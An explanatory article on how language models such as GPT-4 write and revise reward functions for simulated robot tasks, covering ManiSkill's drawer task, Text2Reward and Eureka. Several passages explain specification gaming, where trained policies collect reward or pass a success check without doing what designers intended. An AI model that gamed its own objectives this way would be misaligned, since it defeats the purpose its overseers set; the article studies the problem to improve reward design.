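# Language models that write robot tasks, reward functions and curricula in simulation

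## What has to be written before a robot can learn in simulation

Many robots now learn to move in a physics simulator, a program that computes how bodies fall, collide and slide. The robot learns a policy, which is a controller, usually a neural network, that takes in the robot's observations and outputs its next action. A policy may need millions of time steps of practice before it works well, and a simulator can run thousands of attempts in parallel without wearing out a real robot.

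A simulator supplies the physics, but someone, usually a researcher, has had to write the task by hand, specifying which objects are in the room, where the robot starts, what counts as success and what earns the policy credit along the way. Since 2023, several research groups have used large language models for parts of this work. These models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write program code as well as prose. Typically the model writes code, the simulator uses it to train a policy, and the results go back to the model for another attempt.

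### One task, written out

Opening a cabinet drawer is a good task to look at closely. It was among the four tasks in *ManiSkill* (2021), an open-source benchmark for robots that handle objects, and the project publishes the whole program for a current version. Between them, ManiSkill's source code for *open_cabinet_drawer* and the documentation of a similar task, MotrixLab's *RM65 Open Cabinet*, show what has to exist before training can start:

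- Models of the robot and the objects. ManiSkill uses Fetch, an arm on a wheeled base, and draws its cabinets from a library of 3D furniture with working joints.
- A starting state. All drawers are shut. Fetch stands 1.6 to 1.8 metres from the cabinet and faces it, give or take 9 degrees. The program picks a cabinet and one of its drawers at random.
- Observations. MotrixLab's policy receives 84 numbers at each step: the positions and speeds of seven joints, the position and orientation of the handle relative to the gripper, and the last nine actions.
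- Actions. In MotrixLab's case these are seven numbers per step.
- A reward function, which scores each moment of the robot's behaviour.
- A success check, which returns whether the drawer is open.
- A training algorithm and a time limit. ManiSkill allows 100 steps per attempt.
- Ranges for whatever should vary. Engineers who want to run the policy on a physical robot later (sim-to-real transfer) often vary friction, mass and similar quantities during training, so that the policy tolerates the real values. This is domain randomization. ManiSkill's drawer file varies the furniture and the starting position but sets no range for friction or mass. MotrixLab adds noise to the sensor readings, and now and then drops the reading of the handle altogether.

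Even the simple parts of this list take work. According to a comment in ManiSkill's file, drawers sometimes slid open by themselves on the first step. The programmer had not found the cause, and the code includes a workaround.

### Learning from reward, learning from examples

The usual way to train such a policy is reinforcement learning. The policy begins by moving more or less at random. After every step the reward function returns a number, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of those numbers over time. Later rewards normally count for less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write the return from time t as

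`G_t = R_(t+1) + γ·R_(t+2) + γ²·R_(t+3) + …`

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of its face value.

Much of the work on robots uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation, and shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than the estimate. It also limits each update so that one batch of experience doesn't change the policy too much.

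Imitation learning does not need a reward function. Instead, the policy trains on recordings of successful attempts and learns to reproduce the actions in them. *ManiSkill* supplied about 36,000 such recordings for its four tasks. A person or a program has to produce these recordings, and a success check is still needed to separate the successful attempts from the failures.

The simplest reward for reinforcement learning is a sparse one, such as 1 if the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. It matches the goal exactly but is very hard to learn from. A robot that starts a metre and a half away and moves at random will almost never open the drawer within 100 steps, so nearly every attempt scores zero and the reward doesn't distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. A dense reward gives partial credit for progress toward opening the drawer. ManiSkill's list of *Mobile Manipulation Tasks* offers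 the drawer task with either kind of reward.

In the dense version, the reward while the drawer is shut is `1 − tanh(5d)`, where d is the distance in metres from the gripper to the handle. This is 0.76 at five centimetres but only 0.01 at half a metre, so even the dense reward gives little guidance from far away. The constant 5 is one of the things a designer would have to tune. Once the drawer has moved a thousandth of the required distance, this reaching term jumps to 2, regardless of where the gripper is. A second term rises from 0 to 2 as the drawer slides out and becomes 3 when the drawer passes the required opening, for a total reward of 5.

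Partial credit of this kind is called shaping, and it risks changing which policy is best. Certain forms of shaping provably avoid this, but Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that the improvised shaping most people write is likely to change the best policy.

### The reward, the fitness and the intent

If the reward is only a means of teaching, it can be judged by how well the learner does with it. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) separates the reward that the learner tries to maximise from a fitness function F, which measures how well the learner's life turned out. The best reward is the one whose learner ends up with the highest fitness, a definition the field still uses. The distinction is modelled on evolution, which selects for offspring, yet animals find food, play and exploration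 rewarding in themselves, presumably because ancestors with those rewards left more offspring.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods that automate the job, puts this reward design problem in a compact form:

`R* = argmax over R of E[ F( A_M(R) ) ]`

In the formula, R is a candidate reward function and A_M is the whole training procedure in environment M, so A_M(R) is the policy produced by training on R. F gives that policy a score. E averages the score over training runs, because training involves chance and two runs on the same reward can end differently. The goal is to find the R with the highest average score. In the drawer task, F would be the share of attempts that pass the success check.

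Evaluating one R means training at least one policy from start to finish, so the search takes a lot of compute. The formula does not require R to resemble F.

Singh and colleagues showed how much the best reward function can differ from the fitness measure, F. Their learner moved around a six-by-six grid with two boxes. A closed box held food, but once the learner opened it, the food escaped unless the learner ate it on the next step. F was the number of meals. They tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded eating, but among the states in which the learner was hungry, it also gave a higher reward to those in which a box had just opened. A learner trained on it ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Under the best reward that depended on eating alone, the learner mostly stayed by one box and waited for it to close. It ate less over its lifetime, even though its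 reward matched F more closely.

On that grid F was beyond dispute, because the experimenters had declared that meals were what mattered. With a drawer, the designer's intent is a third thing to keep track of, and F is only code meant to capture it. In ManiSkill's file, each of the three differs from the next. The task's written description requires the drawer to be at least 90% open, but the success check accepts 75%. A policy can therefore pass every attempt without meeting the description, and further training would not reveal the problem.

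The reward and the success check also differ on speed. The success check requires the drawer to be nearly still, moving at no more than 0.1 metres per second, but the dense reward gives the full 5 points to any drawer past the threshold, however fast it is moving. This may do little harm, since a drawer that someone flings open tends to stop at the end of its rail. Still, a moving drawer can satisfy R but not F, in a short program that people wrote and published for others to use.

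The designer's intent also includes many requirements that nobody writes down, such as not wrenching the handle off or shoving the cabinet across the floor. Researchers call it specification gaming when a policy scores well on the written reward or check without doing what the designer meant. DeepMind attributes this to a misspecified task rather than a fault in the learning algorithm.

### How people do it by hand

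Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The earlier *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) covers eight self-driving publications whose researchers described how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum of terms and adjusted it by hand until the policy looked satisfactory.

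A second figure from the same survey is often cited with the first. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early system in which a language model writes and revises rewards, cites the survey for the finding that 89% of practitioners consider their own rewards sub-optimal. The survey actually asked about behaviour after training, and four of the 24 respondents said they had seen nothing suboptimal, which leaves 83%. The difference hardly matters in so small a sample, and by either figure most practitioners were unhappy with their results.

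Booth and colleagues gave 30 participants, mostly graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning, about an hour to design a reward function for a tiny grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. The goal is for the agent to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. The reward function consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

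Even so, 53% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some placements of the food and water. One participant gave +0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was a fairly good state. Under that reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step. Most participants reasoned this way, ranking states by how good they seemed, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Nearly all of them also shaped their rewards, although the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward.

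The study also found that a reward can suit one training algorithm and fail with another, which matters for any method that automates the search for rewards. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. A reward can therefore be judged only together with the procedure that trains on it, which the formula represents as A_M.

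### Why code, and why a language model

Designing rewards by hand is slow, and experts are not very good at it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that the loop of guessing a reward, training, watching the result and guessing again is nicknamed "graduate student descent." Each pass ends in a number, so the loop looks suitable for automation.

Earlier attempts to automate reward design either adjusted the weights of terms that a person had already chosen or searched through small symbolic programs, which took many training runs. Language models changed this because everything in the drawer task is already code. Ma and colleagues define the problem so that every component, from the environment to the reward, is code, and they give the model the environment's source code. The model can then write a reward term that uses the variable for the handle's position. GenSim, another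 system from 2023, uses a model to write whole tabletop tasks in the same way.

Code also has the advantage that running it produces feedback for the model. If a generated reward refers to a variable that does not exist, the program crashes and returns an error message. If it runs, training yields a success rate and a record of how each reward term behaved. These results are text or numbers, so they can go into the model's next prompt. Fast simulators make this practical. The one Ma and colleagues used runs on graphics processors and, by their account, speeds up policy learning by up to a thousandfold.

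The model has only the code and a sentence describing the task, and that sentence may leave out part of what the person intends. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* illustrates its terms with a robot that should pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds, but the description for the model reads "Lift the cube and hold it at the green marker." A person writing the reward by hand might remember the two seconds. Since the model isn't given that requirement, someone still has to supply a fitness function that counts two-second holds, or look at what the robot does.

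Researchers first had language models write the reward, then the other parts of the task, and each of these parts can be wrong in a different way.

| What the model writes | In the drawer task | The risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Credit for reaching the handle and pulling | The policy collects the credit without opening the drawer as intended |
| Task code | The goal, the starting positions and the success check | The goal is impossible, or the check passes the wrong behaviour |
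| Scene | The cabinet, its size and whatever stands around it | Objects overlap, block the drawer or look like no real kitchen |
| Curriculum (a sequence of training tasks or environments) | Half-open drawers first, shut ones later | The steps are too hard to learn from, or never lead to the real task |
| Randomization ranges | Limits for friction, mass and sensor noise | Narrow ranges leave out the real robot's values; wide ones make the task too hard to learn |

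## Writing a first reward function from a description

To turn "Open the drawer" into a reward function, a language model needs details of the simulator, such as its name for the handle, whether distances are in metres, and whether a function can detect a grasp. Since 2023, researchers have supplied these details in several ways, which differ mainly in how much a person prepares and how much the model decides. All of them can produce a reward function in a single pass, before any policy has trained on it.

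### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the model little freedom. They wrote a small set of reward terms by hand, such as one that penalises the distance between two named objects and one that penalises the gap between a joint's position and its target. The total reward is

`R = −Σ w_i · n(r_i)`

Each r_i measures how far the robot is from meeting one part of the goal and is zero when the robot meets that part. The function n turns that gap into a penalty, and w_i is the penalty's weight. The model chooses which terms to use and fills in the targets. The researchers set the default weights so that the terms would have about the same magnitude.

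GPT-4 does its part in two steps. First it completes a form in English. The form for a robot hand has blanks for what the palm should move close to, which object should end up near which, and, if relevant, whether the drawer or faucet should be open. A second call to the model then turns the completed form into code. For "Open the drawer", the two lines that matter are:

```
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "drawer_handle")
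set_joint_fraction_reward("drawer", 1)
```

When Yu and colleagues removed the form and asked for code directly, the model often left out the first line. It rewarded the open drawer but included nothing to bring the hand to the handle.

The robot uses this reward for model predictive control, without training a policy. At every step, a planner searches in simulation for a short sequence of actions that collects the most reward, the robot carries out the first action, and the planner starts again. The user sees the movement immediately and can correct it. Getting a four-legged robot to moonwalk took four instructions, the last of which explained that a moonwalk goes backward while the feet swing as if going forward.

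Yu and colleagues tested 17 tasks in simulation. Nine were for the four-legged robot, including sitting down and standing on its hind legs, and eight were for an arm with a five-fingered hand, including lifting objects, turning on a faucet and opening a drawer. The model wrote ten rewards for each task, and the planner ran each reward 50 times. They report that the system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the model called ready-made movement skills. The main drawback is that someone has to write a new form and new terms for each type of robot.

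### Writing code from a compact description

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write the whole reward function. Someone who knows the simulator first summarises it as a set of Python classes. The robot class has a gripper position and a function that checks for a grasp, the object class has a position and a velocity, and short comments explain each entry. The prompt also includes general advice, for example that rewards for handling objects usually combine the distance from gripper to object, the distance from object to goal and a penalty on large actions. The model explains the task in words and then writes the code. If the code crashes, the error message goes back to the model.

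*Text2Reward* can also search a library of earlier instructions and working rewards, and add the most similar pair to the prompt as an example. *DrS* (2024), which proposes learning rewards from success signals instead, lists this library and access to the task's source code as assumptions of *Text2Reward*.

Unlike the template rewards, these rewards are used to train a policy by reinforcement learning. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, ten from the Meta-World benchmark and seven from ManiSkill2, the generated rewards roughly matched or beat expert-written ones in both success rate and speed of learning. Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings to suit the expert rewards, so the comparison probably favoured those. The researchers also used generated rewards to train a simulated one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant" to perform six movements, such as a back flip. Success rates were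 94% to 100%, but the researchers had no expert rewards to compare with and judged success themselves by watching videos.

Free-form code lets a reward work in stages, for example by giving credit for lifting a cube only once the gripper holds it. Xie and colleagues tested whether this matters by removing every "if" statement from expert rewards for six tasks, which left a plain sum of terms like the one in *Language to Rewards*. The three easier tasks still trained about as well as with GPT-4's unaided rewards, but the three harder ones failed.

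People can also comment on the result. In one task the robot had to stack a cube on another and let go, but the first policy kept holding the cube. The researchers commented, "The robot should release cube A after stacking it onto cube B", and then asked for a denser reward. Success rose from zero to nearly 100%. That run started from a draft written with an example, and drafts written without one improved much less. The researchers wrote the comments under a rule that commenters see only the video and the learning curve, not the code.

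### Writing code from the simulator's own source

Ma and colleagues replaced the summary with the environment's source code. A script extracts the parts that define the state and action variables, leaving out any existing reward, and the prompt adds only generic advice about rewards and formatting. A person prepares almost nothing for a new task, so the same prompt works across many robots. After several rounds of revision, the resulting rewards did far better than template-based ones on tasks with two robot hands.

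First drafts are less dependable, and some do not run. Ma and colleagues therefore request 16 at a time. If drafts fail independently and four out of five crash, 97% of batches will still contain at least one that runs. In their experiments, every first batch did. But the policy may still learn nothing useful from a reward that runs.

### What to put in the prompt

Exact variable names matter more as the environment grows. In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rewards for a four-fingered hand that turns an object by touch. The environment has more than 70 variables, and the models often made syntax errors or mixed up variable types when given the prompt from Ma and colleagues. Giving the models the first line of the reward function, with every variable and its type listed, greatly reduced these errors.

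Units and reference values help the model choose sensible numbers. Yu and colleagues state in their prompt that the four-legged robot's torso is about 0.3 metres high when it stands normally and 0.65 metres when it stands upright. They also specify that angles in the code are in radians and that a drawer's position runs from 0 (shut) to 1 (open). They list the functions the model may call, allow it one outside library and tell it not to invent anything else.

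Writing the task description takes some judgement. Field and colleagues found that short descriptions were too vague, while very detailed ones introduced assumptions about how the hand should move.

Ma and colleagues ask the model to return each reward term separately alongside the total, so that anyone revising the reward can see which terms changed during training. Field and colleagues let the model scale the success bonus and the penalty for dropping the object. Previously, the bonus was a fixed number added to whatever reward the model wrote, and it could easily be far too large or too small for a given draft.

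With this change and the variable list, all five language models wrote rewards that led to more than five rotations per episode. Their best policies had managed less than a fifth of a rotation with the original prompt. These are not first-draft scores, because every experiment included five rounds of revision, but those rounds were not enough to make the original prompt work.

### A reward for the drawer

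A reasonable first draft for the drawer task might look like this:

```
def compute_reward(gripper_pos, handle_pos, is_grasped,
                   drawer_pos, target_pos):
    d = norm(gripper_pos - handle_pos)             # metres
    reach = exp(-k * d)                            # 1 at the handle
    grasp = 1.0 if is_grasped else 0.0
    opening = clip(drawer_pos / target_pos, 0, 1)  # 1 = open enough
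    total = reach + grasp + 5 * opening
    return total, {"reach": reach, "grasp": grasp,
                   "opening": opening}
```

A gripper that hovers at the handle receives a reward of about 1 per step, one that holds the handle receives 2, and one that holds the drawer open receives 7. The reward rises at each stage, which encourages the policy to progress to the next. If the weight on the opening term were 0.1 instead of 5, pulling would add at most 0.1 per step and risk losing the 1 for the grasp, so the policy might just hold the handle until time ran out. Potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in progress instead of good positions, is one way to remove that incentive.

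The grasp term is optional because a robot can also hook a finger behind the handle. In *Text2Reward*'s faucet task, a draft that rewarded turning only while the gripper held the handle did worse than one that also allowed the robot to push from one side.

Whether this reward trains at all may depend on k, the constant in the reach term:

| Distance to handle | Reach term, k = 1 | Reach term, k = 30 |
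|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.74 | 0.0001 |
| 0.10 m | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.03 m | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 m | 0.99 | 0.74 |

The policy learns from the change in reward when it moves. At 0.3 metres, moving one centimetre closer adds about 0.007 if k is 1, but only 0.00004 if k is 30. Generated rewards often include a small penalty on the size of each action, and a typical penalty of 0.01 times that size would be far larger than the second figure. Early in training, a policy that tries small movements would then earn more reward by keeping still.

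Close to the handle, the larger constant rewards progress more. Moving from two centimetres away to one adds 0.19 with k at 30, but only 0.01 with k at 1. The slope of the term at distance d is `k·exp(−k·d)`, which is greatest when k equals 1/d. A constant of 30 therefore suits the last three centimetres, and a constant of 1 suits a robot about a metre away. A reward can include a term with each constant. The model's first choice of constants is a guess, because neither the source code nor the task description indicates which values will train well.

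### Common faults in first drafts

Xie and colleagues manually checked 200 first drafts, half of them written with an example in the prompt. With an example, 90% ran correctly, compared with 87% without one. Of the drafts written without an example, 6% used a variable from the wrong class, 3% used a variable that did not exist, 3% had a syntax error or combined arrays of different shapes, and 1% called the wrong package. These errors are easy to fix because the program crashes immediately, and sending the error messages back to the model removed nearly all of them.

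Reward terms that conflict or differ greatly in size do not cause a crash. Xie and colleagues published one of GPT-4's drafts for the ManiSkill2 drawer task that has both problems. It subtracts 0.4 times the distance to the handle, adds 0.4 times the drawer's position relative to its target, subtracts a penalty for large actions, and adds 1.0 whenever the handle is motionless. The drawer starts motionless, so the policy receives this bonus from the first step.

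If the drawer has to slide 30 centimetres, the position term is 0.12 higher on each step once it is open, but each step on which the handle moves loses 1.0. At a discount factor of 0.95, one of the two settings used on ManiSkill2, opening the drawer increases the discounted return only if the movement takes about two steps or is slow enough to count as motionless. The expert-written function rewards stillness only in the final stage.

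GPT-4's published draft for a cabinet door is the same code, yet Xie and colleagues show a policy that opens the door after training on a reward function written without an example in the prompt. The units may explain this, because a door's joint position is an angle in radians. Swinging the door 90 degrees improves the position term by 0.63 per step, about five times as much as opening the drawer. The sample prompt in *Text2Reward* describes a joint's position without giving a unit.

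It is hard to tell from reading a reward function whether it will work, because mismatched terms do not always prevent learning. The draft for the hopper's back flip subtracts 100, far more than it gives for rotating, whenever the top of the body drops below 1.25 metres. The trained policy still flipped in all 100 attempts.

On harder tasks, more of the drafts fail in training. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined reward functions that the method of Ma and colleagues generated for 20 tasks with two robot hands. With 21.2% of these functions, both reward and success stayed near zero throughout training. In one case, the language model had rewarded a pot's upward speed, which seems relevant to lifting but gave the policy a noisy and misleading signal. With another 10.4%, the policy earned a high reward while failing the task.

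### Single-pass results with newer models

Newer models write code that runs more often. In the 70-variable environment of Field and colleagues, 63% of GPT-4o's rewards ran, against 92% for o3-mini and 93% for DeepSeek-R1, both of which reason at length before answering. But GPT-4o's rewards were the most successful. With the best prompt, 84% of its episodes scored above the threshold for solving the task, compared with 28% for o3-mini and 16% for DeepSeek-R1.

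Yang and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of rewards written in one pass. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, the source code and a task description, and had it write 16 rewards for each of six two-handed tasks, with no feedback. Success was close to zero on the harder tasks, such as lifting a pot or pouring from a kettle. Stronger models may do better, but the result suggests that scores in 2023 were high in large part because the tasks were simpler. Picking up a cube in ManiSkill2 involves 51 observed numbers and 7 action values, whereas lifting the pot involves 417 observed numbers and 52 action values.

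Rewards that the model wrote in the same way also poorly distinguished successful attempts from failed ones on a real robot. Yang and colleagues recorded a person steering the robot through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks. They then paired successes with failures and measured how often a reward scored the success higher. The single-pass rewards did so in 62.5% of pairs for picking up a cube, 47.9% for lifting a pot and 51.3% for opening scissors, compared with 50% for guessing.

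To fix this, they gave the model evidence from other tasks. They took about 140 reward functions for 14 training tasks and trained a policy with each of 30 sets of weights per function, roughly 4,200 policies in all. This took about 50 hours on eight GPUs. From the results they estimated which quantities, such as an object's position or the contact force, contribute to success, and told the model to leave out the rest. With this list in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 85% success on the six new tasks, still without revising anything. When the model wrote the list itself from the task description and the available variables, the average was 9%.

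## Improving a reward by training on it and reporting back

Reading a reward function rarely shows whether it will work, so the obvious next step is to train a policy on it and look at the result. Ma and colleagues automated this in Eureka, a loop in which GPT-4 revises its reward functions using the results of training on them. Much of the later work on reward search builds on Eureka or uses it as a baseline.

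### The search, step by step

A person supplies a description of the task, the environment's source code and a fitness function F. GPT-4 sees the scores that F returns but not its code. One run of the search then goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, each independently from the same prompt.
2. For every function that runs, PPO trains one policy.
3. F scores each policy.
4. A script takes the highest-scoring reward in the batch and writes its reward reflection, which lists the values of every reward term and of F at intervals during training.
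5. If this reward also beats the best one from earlier batches, the script saves it as the run's result so far.
6. GPT-4 receives the batch's best reward, the reflection and a request for improvements, and writes the next 16.

A run consists of five such batches. Ma and colleagues make five runs per task, each from scratch, in case one gets stuck with a poor design. To score a final reward, they train five new policies on it and average the results.

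GPT-4 always revises the winner of the latest batch, even if an earlier batch produced a better reward. Ma and colleagues drop the older rewards from the prompt to keep it short and report that this works well, but Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, object that one bad batch can set the search back. Each candidate also gets only one training run, whereas the formula for the reward design problem averages over many. With 16 candidates in a batch, the winner may have scored highest partly by luck, so the five fresh policies trained at the end are an important check.

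The search trains many policies. Each run generates five batches of 16 rewards, or 80 in all, and each task gets five runs, or 400 rewards. Of these, 80 are first drafts and 320 are revisions. Rewards that crash use almost no compute. Across the 29 tasks in the main experiment, the total is 11,600 reward functions. One run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, so one task could occupy that machine for up to five days. By comparison, the Eureka-style baseline in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), which uses GPT-6 Astra, tries only four rewards in total.

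### What goes into a reflection

A success rate of zero gives no indication of which part of a reward is at fault, but the values of the separate terms can. One of the published reflections is for a simulated humanoid that has to run as fast as possible, with F measuring how much ground it covers. The best reward in the second batch was

`R = exp(v) + exp(h)`

where v is the forward speed and h is the height of the torso. The script recorded ten snapshots during training, including these four:

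| | 1st | 4th | 7th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed term | 1.05 | 66.72 | 148.37 | 204.21 |
| Height term | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| F | −0.05 | 2.95 | 3.52 | 3.67 |
| Steps per attempt | 32 | 124 | 135 | 136 |

The prompt includes advice on reading such numbers. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. If a term hardly changes, training cannot optimise it as written, and GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or remove it. If one term is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale it to a proper range.

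Here the height term is flat and the speed term ends up about 60 times as large. GPT-4 pointed out the flat height term and wrote a new reward:

`R = exp(v/5) + exp(h/10) − exp(|a|/5)`

The last term penalises wasted energy, where |a| is the overall size of the action. At five metres per second, the speed term falls from 148 to 2.7. The height term also shrinks, but less. With the torso at 1.2 metres, a small change in height now counts about nine times as much as before, relative to an equally small change in speed. The best F during training rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

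### Three kinds of edit

Ma and colleagues distinguish three kinds of edit: changing a constant, changing the form of a term and adding a term. The humanoid example contains the first and the third. All three appear in their illustration for the Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation:

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Change a constant | `exp(−20 · rotation error)` | `exp(−30 · rotation error)` |
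| Change the form | `distance` from the object to the nearest fingertip | `exp(−10 · distance)` |
| Add a term | (none) | a penalty of `exp(−5 · (spin − 0.5))` when the object's spin exceeds 0.5 |

The second edit corrects a mistake in the earlier version, which added the distance itself to the reward, so the policy earned more by keeping its fingers away from the object.

The third edit introduces a mistake. A penalty on spin should grow as the object spins faster, but this one peaks at 1 just above the threshold and nearly vanishes by a spin of 1.5. In one of the published runs, GPT-4 added a penalty of the same shape and wrote that it would discourage large angular velocities. F still rose from 9.29 consecutive successes to 10.43.

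Something similar happened in a task where one hand passes an object to the other. Because the rotation term was flat, GPT-4 edited the reward to make it more sensitive to rotation. The edit made it less sensitive, because it cut the constant on the rotation error from 0.2 to 0.1. It also raised the constant on distance from 10 to 12.5. Success rose from 33% to 64%. The change to the distance term may have caused the improvement, or the second training run may have gone better by chance.

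So GPT-4's explanations are not a reliable guide to why a revised reward works. The search can still find better rewards because it selects among the 16 revisions by their scores, regardless of the reasoning behind them.

### Results on 29 tasks

The experiments covered 29 tasks and ten robots in the Isaac Gym simulator. Nine tasks came with the simulator, such as balancing a pole on a cart, hovering with a quadcopter and opening a drawer. The other 20 came from a benchmark for a pair of Shadow Hands, which have to throw and catch objects, pour from a kettle or open scissors. Both sets appeared around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 probably had not memorised much about them.

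Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with the dense rewards that the benchmarks' designers had written. They also trained policies on F alone, which is usually sparse. Because F means something different in each of the nine simulator tasks, they put the scores on a common scale:

`normalised score = (method − sparse) / |human − sparse|`

A reward that does no better than F alone scores 0, and one that matches the human reward scores 1.

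Eureka's rewards were at or above human level on all nine simulator tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, or 24 of 29 (83%). The paper's abstract gives 83% as the share of tasks on which Eureka outperforms human experts, so the figure appears to count ties as wins.

The other headline figure is an average normalised improvement of 52% over the human rewards, which does not mean that the robots succeeded 52% more often. The normalised score divides a reward's gain over the sparse reward by the human reward's gain over it, so a moderate improvement produces a large score when the human reward barely beats the sparse one. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the drawer task again in *RF-Agent* and found success rates of 0.11 with the human reward and 0.04 with the sparse one. At those rates, a reward that opened the drawer half the time would score 6.6. One of Eureka's drawer rewards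 scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, so a few such scores could not dominate the result.

The drawer reward that scored 11.98 has unusually unbalanced terms. Two terms, each worth at most 1, reward the gripper and its fingers for being at the handle. The third is `exp(20 · opening)`, which is 1 when the drawer is shut and about 2,400 when it has opened far enough to satisfy F. This goes against the advice to keep the terms in proportion, but it means that a policy that has reached the handle risks very little reward by pulling.

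Ma and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 was just rewriting the human rewards. They computed Eureka's reward and the human one at every step of a training run and measured the correlation between them. Most correlations were weak, and they were weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative, including −0.30 for this drawer reward. Ma and colleagues suggest that in such cases Eureka discovers principles of reward design that contradict human intuition.

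The other negatively correlated reward that Eureka publishes, for the Shadow Hand, looks more like a bug. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers. Multiplying two orientations number by number and adding up the products gives 1 or −1 if they match and 0 if they are half a turn apart. GPT-4 treated this sum as a distance, so the rotation term is the same for a perfect match with a sum of 1 as for an object half a turn off. The trained policy nevertheless reached a normalised score of 1.45. Eureka may still find new principles, but a low correlation with the human reward is weak evidence that it does.

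The results also depend on the language model. With GPT-3.5, Eureka's scores fell but still matched or exceeded human level on most of the nine simulator tasks. When Gao and colleagues later re-ran Eureka, the average normalised score was 0.63 with GPT-4o mini and 2.00 with GPT-4o.

The method does not seem to depend on one simulator's code. Ma and colleagues also tested it on a humanoid in MuJoCo, a different physics simulator, where the observations are a single array of 376 numbers that a comment block explains. They changed only one formatting tip in the prompt. The resulting policy ran at a speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the policy trained on the human-written reward.

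### What the feedback contributes

The average first batch was worse than the human rewards, and the scores passed human level only after several rounds of revision. Some of this improvement would happen without feedback, since drawing more samples raises the best score. To isolate the effect of revision, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 first drafts and compared the best of them with the best reward after two batches of 16. The two-batch search did better on both sets of tasks, so revising helped more than writing the same number of extra first drafts.

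This comparison covers only one round of revision. The advantage of feedback could grow or shrink with a larger budget, so comparing 80 first drafts with a full run, or 400 with all five runs, would have been informative.

A second experiment kept the rounds of revision but removed the values of the individual reward terms, so the feedback to GPT-4 showed only how F had changed during training. The average normalised score on the nine simulator tasks fell by 28.6%. The loss was greater for robots with many joints and sensors, where there are more ways for a reward to go wrong. Ma and colleagues averaged over the restarts for this experiment but used the best restart for their main results, so the 28.6% cannot be subtracted from the main scores. The drop suggests that much of Eureka's performance comes from repeated sampling and selection by F, and that the detailed reflection adds a substantial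 amount.

### Spinning a pen

Ma and colleagues then tried a task that no existing benchmark covered. The Shadow Hand had to spin a pen between its fingers in a fixed pattern for as many cycles as possible. To create the task, they replaced the cube in the simulator's cube-turning task with a pen and left the physics unchanged.

The training had two stages. In the first, the goal was to turn the pen to a random orientation, and after each success the simulator chose another. Eureka searched for a reward for this task and trained a policy on it. In the second, the policy continued training on the same reward, but the targets followed a fixed sequence of poses that made up one spin. Whenever the pen came close enough to one pose, the next became the target, and after the last pose the sequence began again.

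After the second stage, the simulated hand spun the pen for many cycles in a row. A policy with only the first stage of training could not complete one cycle, and neither could a policy trained on the spinning sequence from the start with the same reward. The order of training therefore mattered as well as the reward. GPT-4 wrote the reward, but people chose the order and laid out the poses.

Ma and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of rapid pen spinning with a simulated human-like hand. NVIDIA, where several of them worked, wrote in its announcement that the hand does the tricks as well as a human can. The paper does not compare the policy with human pen spinners, and nobody ran it on a real hand.

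### Starting from a person's reward

In practice, somebody has often already written a reward that works poorly, and Eureka can start from it. Ma and colleagues used the human reward in place of the first batch, trained a policy on it and gave GPT-4 the reflection as usual. They tried this on several of the two-handed tasks, some with good human rewards and some with bad ones. The result was better than both the human reward and the reward Eureka wrote from scratch on every task they tried.

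The kettle task is an example of what GPT-4 can fix. One hand should hold a kettle and the other a bucket, and the kettle's spout should reach the bucket. The human-written reward subtracts each hand's distance from its handle, measured as the sum of all five fingers' distances. Once both sums are below 0.7 metres, it adds a pouring term of `0.5 − 2d`, where d is the distance from the spout to the bucket.

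The reflection showed that the left hand's total averaged 0.88 during training, so the pouring term was mostly switched off. Even when switched on, the term adds only 0.3 with the spout ten centimetres from the bucket, and it is negative beyond 25 centimetres, so bringing both hands into position could lower the reward.

GPT-4 changed the pouring term to `5 · (1 − 2d)`, which equals 4 at ten centimetres and stays positive up to half a metre. It also made the hand terms much flatter. One round of revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%.

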